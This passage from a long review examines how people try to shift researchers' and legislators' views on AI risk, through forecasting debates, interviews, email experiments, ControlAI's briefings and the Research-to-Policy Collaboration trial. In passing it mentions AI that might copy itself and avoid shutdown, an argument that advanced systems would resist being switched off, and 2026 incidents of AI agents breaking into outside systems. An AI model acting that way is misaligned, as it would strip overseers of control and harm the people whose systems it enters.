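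Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned side became less worried. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A control group that made forecasts without debating might well have changed its forecasts just as much.

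### Why they did not converge

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding seems not to have been the main problem. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups differed more over what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

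Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Faster progress in AI capabilities was generally not a strong crux. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, helps to explain this by separating factual premises from causal and moral ones. Someone who thinks that even a highly capable AI would have no goals of its own will not become worried on learning that AI is becoming more capable.

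Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of the tournament's results. Nobody will be able to check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so participants had little to fear from being wrong and may have looked for evidence for what they already believed. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

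Scholars in other fields are somewhat more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on academics who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and for 41% the answer was complicated. But these academics could collect data on the question they disagreed about, which nobody can do for human extinction.

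### Whether the new beliefs are more accurate

A shift towards concern is an improvement only if the earlier estimate of the risk was too low. The Harvard survey, Field's trial and most evaluations like them measure persuasion rather than accuracy. Kestin and Soares found that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of genuine learning. But a skilled speaker with a bad argument can also make people more confident, and the newcomers' confidence rose most.

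Probability theory gives a way to think about this. If E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, a consistent person's present belief must satisfy

P(risk) = P(E) × P(risk | E) + P(not E) × P(risk | not E)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of reassuring news that would lower this estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise, it would rise to 29.7%. The expected estimate is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, so this person can't expect to become more worried on average.

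People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* know roughly what they will hear, so they should become more worried only if the case is stronger than they expected, and less worried if it is weaker. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little before, nine became more worried and none became less worried. The case may have been stronger than they expected, or they may have failed to allow for hearing mainly one side. Organisers could test this by sending a random half of the audience to an equally good talk by a sceptic. If each half moved towards its own speaker's view, the shifts would be evidence of little besides good speaking.

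The percentages also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey linked to the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. The Harvard questionnaire couldn't distinguish between low estimates because its lowest answer was "under 5%". The tournament's median AI specialist and median superforecaster would have ticked the same box, even though their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

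Unusually, some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked against events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that year. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from specialists.

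This should make the sceptics less sure of themselves, but it doesn't settle the argument. Across all the questions whose answers are now known, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that companies will test it properly or that governments will step in. The specialists were also an unrepresentative sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

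Some of the sceptics' objections also deserve an answer on their merits. One of Field's respondents complained that the reading extrapolated a trend without considering that it might level off. Another thought the pressing danger was companies using AI unethically, not AI turning on people. If they are right, persuading a researcher to leave medical imaging to work on the risk of runaway AI would do harm.

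### From belief to different work

The best-documented attempt to follow researchers after a conversation about AI risk began in February and March 2022, when Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. Many of those who disagreed expected testing or ordinary engineering to deal with the problem, and 17 people were more worried about misuse.

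Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% (about 12 people) said it had led them to do anything new at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say they might do seems to be a poor guide to what they later do.

Twelve new actions from roughly 80 hours of conversation would be a good result if the actions mattered and would not have happened anyway, but both are unclear. A "new action" could be as small as reading a paper, and the researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them. The sample was also unusual. Usually fewer than 5% of people responded to Gates's invitation, and Gates thought this favoured friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. However, the invitation did not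 mention AI safety, which avoided attracting only people already convinced of the risks.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers often don't act on their beliefs. Gates asked 55 people about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others said alignment was not their problem, or that they would want to see examples in current systems. In COM-B terms, the interested researchers lacked capability and opportunity, so a list of unsolved problems close to their speciality might have helped them, but another argument would not have.

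Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered this kind of practical help. It held individual calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. Only 52% of them completed the feedback form, and Arkose reports that 78% of those respondents said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for the rest, the share is about 41% of all participants. Arkose considered bringing a senior researcher's involvement forward by one to three months a great outcome, but this is a much smaller effect than changing the direction of a career.

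Training programmes have more visible results, but their participants have usually chosen the field before they arrive. In a 2024 survey of early cohorts of MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, about three-quarters of respondents were working on alignment, though fewer than half of those surveyed replied. Such programmes reject most applicants, and many of those rejected presumably go into safety work anyway. If 75% of graduates worked in safety five years later, compared with 55% of applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme's estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, not 75. Even that would be too high if graduates were taking jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got.

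A programme could measure its effect by choosing at random among applicants it rates about equally, then following both the accepted and rejected ones for several years. This would add little burden, since the programme has to reject some of them anyway.

People who believe AI poses severe risks can respond in quite different ways. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and their companies build some of the most capable systems. A researcher who becomes convinced that AI could be overwhelmingly powerful may study how to control it, or may join whoever is building it fastest. In the second case, convincing them would probably have added to the risk.

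People can sometimes take useful action without changing their minds. Several of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project were worried about AI despite their low forecasts. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%. Both sides also wanted to know whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities. An organiser could ask a sceptical researcher to help design a test for them without first changing the researcher's forecast for 2100.

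## Emails, briefings and demonstrations for legislators

Companies seldom adopt rules that would put them behind their rivals, so some advocates focus on legislators, who could bind every company at once. They email legislators' offices, brief members in person and show staff how AI can be misused. They usually want legislators to act publicly, such as by signing a statement, sponsoring a bill or voting for one.

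### What policymakers already believe

Many policymakers already think governments should regulate AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%, probably in large part because ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. If an advocacy group had briefed these officials during that time, it could easily have attributed the increase to its briefings, even though support would have risen without them.

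The officials worried mostly about familiar harms. By 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. But 52% said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. In COM-B terms, they lacked psychological capability more than motivation. They also had little reason to learn, since 57% thought they were unlikely to face such a decision in the next few years.

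British legislators seem to know little about AI. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with it. Most had used a chatbot occasionally, for instance to help with a speech.

National security specialists are more worried about severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, including former under secretaries and retired military officers. Mauro (2026) reports the results in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years, and over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. That second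 figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who find the risk just tolerable. The sample is also unusual, because 93% had already worked on AI policy.

In the same survey, 70% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. Policymakers can evidently be more convinced of a danger than some of the people who work on the technology.

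### An email experiment with state legislators

The best test of outreach to legislators about AI is a field experiment that Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December.

Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, giving only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email had one version about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

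Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. They also found the two frames equally effective, regardless of political party.

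These percentages are relative increases, and their practical importance depends on how many offices in the control group engaged:

absolute difference = control group's rate × relative increase

Schiff and Schiff's summaries of the experiment don't give the control group's rate, so the table shows the result for three assumed rates.

| Engaged in the control group (assumed) | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 emails |
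|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 6 to 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14 to 17 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 28 to 34 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low. If the three kinds of email went to equal numbers of offices, each group had about 2,400 offices, and a 28% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance unless at least about 4% of the control group had engaged. But even if 10% had engaged, about 97 of every 100 emails would have made no difference to whether an office engaged.

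Part of the effect may also come from the links themselves, since a fact sheet on a named subject is more tempting to open than an organisation's home page, whatever the reader thinks of AI. The comparison between stories and fact sheets is fairer because both offered something specific to read.

Experiments with emails about substance use support the use of stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers sent legislators fact sheets, with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails per trial. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often if the sender also told a personal story about addiction or about their reasons for studying it. An engineer who had left an AI company over safety concerns could try the same approach. It seems wiser to combine a story with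 evidence, as these emails did, than to choose between them.

A click may not affect how a legislator votes. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, and a legislator who reads a fact sheet may disagree with it or have no relevant bill to support. If the control rate was 5% and all 7,300 offices had received a story, about 124 more of them would have engaged. If one in 50 of those then sponsored a bill they would otherwise have ignored, the campaign would have produced two or three sponsorships. That would be an excellent result for an email, but nobody knows whether the share is one in 50 or one in 5,000. Researchers who ran a trial in the US Congress came closer to an answer by examining the bills that members introduced.

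Emails also got much more engagement from offices in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures, and from those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Part-time legislators with no staff may have the least time to read such emails, even though they may need the information most.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), relies on meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only 14 were for staff alone, so ControlAI usually reached the legislators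 themselves, which researchers often fail to do with surveys.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez begins with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of people who signed it, so that the warning comes from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies instead of an unknown campaigner. García Martínez then explains that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. The briefing ends with a request to support ControlAI's own statement, which in COM-B terms gives legislators an opportunity to act as well as a reason. One parliamentarian interrupted an early briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now mentions possible actions sooner.

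About one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians agreed to support the statement, although staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, the statement had more than 100 supporters.

Public support is observed behaviour, so it is better evidence than a click or a polite remark after a meeting. Signing was still fairly easy for some legislators. The statement urged the UK to keep "its promise" of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to do what it had already said it would.

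### Whether support spread between colleagues

García Martínez says the campaign grew in three stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to be first. The number then rose steadily with each round of briefings, to between 40 and 50. After that it rose faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part.

The numbers fit this account. The first 70 briefings produced about 24 supporters, and the next 70 coincided with more than 75 new ones. That is more than one supporter per new briefing, so some people must have signed without a new briefing from García Martínez.

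Other explanations fit equally well. In a simple model of the campaign,

new supporters per month = a + b × S

where S is the number of existing supporters, b is how many colleagues each of them brings in per month, and a is the number who join for any other reason. On ControlAI's account, b is well above zero. But if b were zero and a rose from two a month to eight because the news about AI was getting worse, the total would also speed up. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development helped. Constituents were also writing to their MPs through an email tool on ControlAI's website, so the campaign may have worked for reasons other than the briefings. And supporters presumably introduced the colleagues they thought most likely to agree, some of whom might have signed anyway.

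Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 100 would have spoken out regardless. For example, in a House of Lords speech on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in the UK, which is close to what ControlAI wants (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the peer also mentioned having first spoken on the subject in their twenties, so they might have spoken out regardless.

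ControlAI could fairly easily run a trial, because it can't approach everyone at once. It could randomly choose which half of the House of Commons to invite first, then compare how many members of each half had signed after six months. If 10% of the first 325 signed and 4% of the others did, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. If support spreads between colleagues, some members still waiting for an invitation would sign too, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

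Researchers can also measure this spread if they know who is connected to whom. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* describes a field experiment designed to measure it among American state legislators, in which legislators counted as connected if they had signed the same environmental statements. In Britain, a researcher could check whether members on the waiting list signed more often when more of their close colleagues had received an early invitation.

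### From signatures to legislation

The campaign has led to a bill, which has not become law. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes to ControlAI. The bill aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the UK and to set up monitoring powers, according to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. Bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support.

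The government was also exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In October the AI minister announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The House of Commons then scheduled its first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI for 19 November (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

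ControlAI may have contributed to some of this, but Burnham gave a different reason. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the prime minister quotes a letter that had arrived the day before from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. Ministers also had reason to act after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. But Burnham's colleagues had been raising the subject for two years, which may have made him more willing to take the letter seriously.

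### Demonstrations of AI misuse

Some advocates demonstrate AI's dangers to legislators. Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the Civic AI Security Program (CivAI), a non-profit that builds demonstrations with publicly available AI tools. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staff in Sacramento, California. CivAI used information about real people from the web, such as their LinkedIn profiles, to generate simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and fake news stories about them. With permission, it also cloned the voice and face of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, who called the session "a wake-up call".

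A demonstration lets people experience what a system can do. This may help because many of the legislators and staff García Martínez met had been unimpressed by AI. One British aide thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. An official who ran CivAI's demonstration for Arizona's county election staff said people told him they now really understood.

Nobody seems to have measured what these audiences did next. Many legislators were already acting on the problem, and 25 states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections by the time of the 2025 Sacramento session. A fair test would show the demonstration to a random half of interested offices and send the other half a written account of the same facts, then count the bills, amendments and hearing questions that followed from each group.

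Demonstrations also favour dangers that are easy to stage. A cloned voice takes minutes to produce and everybody in the room understands it. Loss of control over a future AI system is much harder to show, and staff who have just watched a fake politician speak may conclude that fakery is the main risk. CivAI has since built a demonstration about biological attacks, which are a more severe danger. It doesn't recommend particular policies, so viewers have to decide for themselves what the law should be.

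### Whether advocates or researchers are scarcer

García Martínez argues that the field needs more advocacy, and quotes an estimate by the blogger Mass_Driver that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because the main problem is that AI companies have bad incentives, which papers don't change. British parliamentarians typically have two to five staff, few of whom have time to look for long technical papers. Mass_Driver reports that in late 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. More research would not have helped those offices, since the information already existed.

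The ratio by itself can't settle the matter. A simple way to compare the two kinds of work is

expected benefit = P × V

where P is the chance that a proposal becomes law and V is how much good it would do. Advocates mainly raise P and researchers mainly raise V. Suppose that a bill has a 2% chance of passing and would do 100 units of good. An extra advocate who raised the chance to 3% would add one unit of expected benefit, and so would an extra researcher who improved the bill's value to 150. What matters is how much one more person of each kind would achieve, and nobody has measured that.

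V can also be negative, in which case better advocacy does more harm. A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built such a system. Companies will evade the ban if the definition is too loose, but an overly broad definition could stop useful medical research. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether an AI system would resist human control, so some of the research that legislators need is unfinished.

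The answer probably also depends on the political moment. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone notes that political interest rises and falls for reasons such as elections and competing priorities, and that better arguments have a limited effect. When interest is low, Whittlestone suggests proposals that also serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks, provided they really do serve those goals. Experts can meanwhile draft regulation that isn't yet politically possible, so that it is ready if an incident changes political opinion. After the events of 2026, legislators in Britain and the US are clearly interested, which strengthens the case for sending people to talk to them and makes detailed, workable drafts more urgent.

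### The lobbying objection

Critics can reasonably call all this interest-group lobbying. ControlAI is unelected, but it wrote a bill, found an MP to introduce it and published the letter supporting it. Its briefings present one side of a question on which experts disagree, to legislators who have little background in the subject and no staff to check what they hear. Campaigners' sincerity doesn't remove the problem, since many industry lobbyists are sincere too.

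ControlAI replies that technology companies lobby far more. García Martínez cites 2024 figures according to which Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in the US, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, or 299 in total. Technology companies and investors were also preparing to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterms through two super PACs, which can raise unlimited money to influence elections. Several British parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

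The imbalance is real, though these figures exaggerate it. Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes, labour law and delivery drones, and American figures are little guide to lobbying in Westminster. More importantly, company lobbying is a reason to give legislators another point of view, but it isn't evidence that ControlAI's view is right. Legislators who hear from two opposing interest groups won't necessarily get closer to the truth.

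A better defence is that ControlAI does much of its work in the open. Its statement, supporters and draft bill are public, so opponents can respond. García Martínez also advises advocates to give every party the same message and to admit what they don't know. Legislators could protect themselves further by inviting a sceptic and an advocate to the same briefing. ControlAI would probably get fewer signatures this way, but they would be better evidence that its case is sound.

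### When AI becomes a party issue

Legislators are much harder to persuade once they judge an issue by which party supports it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American states avoided this in the early years of AI policy. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both the survey and the debates showed broad support across parties, even for regulation.

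Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. A bill about facial recognition, for instance, can become a fight over policing, on which the parties already have fixed positions. Successful sponsors avoided such fights by relying on academics whom both parties trusted, proposing flexible rules, and placing bills in less contentious policy areas, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". This last tactic later became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from general principles to stricter rules.

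The study probably overstates the early harmony. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and the case studies cover only bills that became law, which leaves out any that partisan conflict killed. Subsystem shopping suits narrow rules, such as one for insurers' algorithms, better than a law on catastrophic risk, which doesn't fit within any low-profile policy area.

In Hatz and colleagues' surveys of local officials, Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% between 2022 and 2023, and Democratic support rose from 75% to 84%, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI but differed more over particular policies. Agreement that a danger exists may therefore last longer than agreement on what to do about it.

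Advocates can widen the partisan gap through the allies and language they choose. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement began by promising to stop "AI oligarchs". That may appeal to voters who already distrust billionaires, but it gives Republicans who fear the same technology a reason not to support the bill. In Britain, by contrast, Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed ControlAI's letter.

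Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the American elections of November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), so AI did not divide the parties neatly. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few races, and that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring safety did well. Heavy spending evidently doesn't guarantee influence, though a good year for Democrats may have hurt industry-backed candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

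Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But a bill with only Democratic support would probably fail, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. President Trump could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the bill's sponsors would need Republican votes.

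## Long-term contact, training and expert placements in government

A briefing lasts less than an hour, but a bill can take years to become law, and most of the hard questions come up after the briefing. For example, an aide may need to know by the next morning whether a draft definition of "frontier model" would cover a university's weather model, and an adviser who already knows the office can answer that evening.

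Long-term contact gives an adviser a large advantage through timing alone. If an office works on the text of an AI bill for two weeks a year, an email sent on a random date has about a one-in-26 chance of arriving in those weeks, whereas an adviser the staff can phone is available throughout. An expert working inside the office can also write clauses of the bill.

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which over half of American state legislators highly valued research but less than a quarter said they had access to good research. In COM-B terms, these legislators lack opportunity more than motivation, and regular contact with a researcher could provide that opportunity. Other work cited in the paper found that legislators trust universities more than advocacy groups and think tanks.

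### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration

The best-tested programme of this kind is the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC), which began in 2015 and which Max Crowley and Taylor Scott of Penn State University later took on. Its staff act as go-betweens for researchers and legislators. They start by asking an office what it wants to know, whereas most outreach starts with what the researcher wants to say. Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, set out its seven steps:

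1. RPC staff interview an office about its policy goals and look for legislators willing to lead on an issue.
2. They recruit researchers with the relevant expertise into a network.
3. They match researchers with offices.
4. They train the researchers to deal with legislators.
5. The researchers and the office meet to discuss its goals and what evidence would help.
6. Together they agree on next steps and a timetable.
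7. The researchers keep responding to the office's needs, for instance by summarising studies or testifying at a hearing.

The researchers may comment on a draft bill if the office asks, but the programme doesn't allow them to lobby for or against one.

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with ten congressional offices, in which staff made 79 requests for evidence. About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering them. Offices most often asked for a review of ways to prevent a problem (37% of requests) or a summary of its causes (23%).

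### The trial in Congress

In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a way to increase the US Congress's use of research. The trial focused on child and family policy. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the RPC or to a control group that got only publicly available research materials. They separately assigned 226 researchers to the RPC or to a standard set of training materials.

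About six months after a first survey, the offices' staff again reported how much they valued three uses of research. Conceptual use means understanding an issue better, instrumental use means shaping a policy directly, and tactical use means defending or attacking an existing proposal. Offices in the programme valued conceptual use 7% more than the control group did (p = 0.04). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued the other two uses.

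In the first six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language, such as a reference to scientific findings or a call for a new study. Compared with the control group, 23% more of the RPC offices introduced a bill with research language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce any child and family bill, as the programme intended.

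Contact with policymakers fell significantly during the trial among researchers in the control group, but not among those in the RPC group. The programme seems to have prevented a decline more than it increased contact.

The statistical evidence is modest. If the control group averaged 4 on the five-point survey scale, a 7% difference is only about 0.3 points. Unless the p-value of 0.04 already accounts for the three uses tested, a standard correction would raise it to about 0.12. The staff also knew they had just received free help from people who care about research, which may have influenced their answers.

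The result for bills doesn't rely on staff self-reports, but its strength depends on what "23% more" means. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. The calculation below assumes two groups of 46 offices, which fits the reported percentages.

| Meaning of "23% more" | RPC offices | Control offices | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
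| A relative increase | 72% | 58% | About one time in six |
| A gap of 23 percentage points | 77% | 54% | About one time in fifty |

Crowley and Scott's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* calls the difference statistically significant, which suggests the second reading is correct. Even on that reading, the true gap could be from about 4 to 43 points.

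### Whether research language means better policy

A bill that orders an agency to study chatbots counts as containing research language, even if legislators ordered the study to avoid a decision. A bill that cites three favourable studies and ignores thirty others also counts. A sensible bill doesn't count if the evidence for it appears only in the sponsor's briefing notes and not in the bill's text.

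Bills with research language become law more often. Crowley and Scott report that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to pass if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. Buttikofer's *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (2026) describes a study of 27,703 state bills mentioning child abuse or neglect, in which those that became law were 25–27% more likely to contain research terms.

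The research terms may not have helped these bills pass. In the same study, bills with more sponsors, or with sponsors from both parties, were also more likely to contain research language, and such bills are more likely to pass anyway. Citation habits also differ by party, with Democratic-controlled congressional committees citing research papers significantly more often than Republican-controlled ones, according to The Journalist's Resource. Bills that pass easily can also be bad policy.

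A better test would be to remove the sponsors' names from the trial's 108 bills and ask independent experts whether each bill's provisions fit the evidence. If the RPC offices' bills scored higher, the programme would have improved the bills' content as well as their vocabulary.

### Who formed the relationships

The RPC's theory is that contact between researchers and legislators grows into a lasting relationship, and that legislators then use more research. In *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and five RPC staff, and observed 24 of the meetings between researchers and congressional aides, to see whether this happened.

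Researchers and policymakers showed no sign of forming long-term relationships. Most contact was brief and tied to a single meeting. Aides got to know the RPC's staff instead, since the staff scheduled the meetings and sent the follow-up material. Several researchers never learned what happened to their work, and one wondered whether it "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

Some of the problems were practical. Aides found it confusing to face so many researchers at once, and some couldn't tell the RPC from the Congressional Research Service, which already answers Congress's questions. Most researchers didn't watch the recorded training, though they found a preparation session just before the meetings useful.

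Guillot-Wright and Oliver also concluded that aides' attitudes to evidence had not changed, which conflicts with the survey result. Seventeen interviewees are too few to rule out a 7% change, but the disagreement is another reason to treat that number cautiously. If the programme did change the bills, the most likely explanation is that offices gained one reliable person to ask. That would make the RPC easier to copy, because a few permanent staff are easier to organise than hundreds of friendships between professors and aides.

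### Repeat tests and the case of AI

Nobody has yet repeated the congressional result. Hoelscher and colleagues adapted the programme for the Texas legislature and matched 45 researchers with 21 offices. This showed that the programme could run there, but the study had no control group. The legislature meets for only 140 days every two years, which left little time for the meetings and planning in steps 5 and 6.

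Scott, Collier and colleagues describe a much larger trial, in which the Penn State team emailed state legislators. Over about a year, 3,034 legislators on health committees and their staff got up to 75 emails from researchers with short summaries of evidence, and 1,016 legislators got none. The group that got emails wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. The trial supports sending well-timed summaries, but posts require even less of a legislator than bills do, and getting emails from researchers is quite different from having a relationship with them.

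Penn State's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use* is a proper repeat trial of the RPC, now under way in 30 state legislatures. It will measure research language in bills after the programme and again six months later. Its lead investigators, Crowley and Scott, have a stake in the programme, so a test by an unconnected team would also be valuable.

The programme costs about $1,600 per congressional office, according to Scott, Crowley and colleagues. If it raises the share of offices that introduce a bill with research language by 14 to 23 percentage points, it costs roughly $7,000 to $11,000 for each additional office that introduces one, not counting the researchers' unpaid time.

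An AI version could use the same seven steps, and some requests would be easy to meet, such as which dangerous abilities evaluators can already test for or how another country defines a powerful model. But child policy has decades of trials to summarise, while AI specialists disagree about how large the biggest risks are and even how to measure them. Many of the best-informed specialists also work for companies that a bill would regulate. The RPC's staff would need to put each office in touch with researchers who disagree with each other and explain what they disagree about. An organisation campaigning for a particular law, as ControlAI does, couldn't credibly play this neutral role.

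### Mayors, trainee officials and city governments

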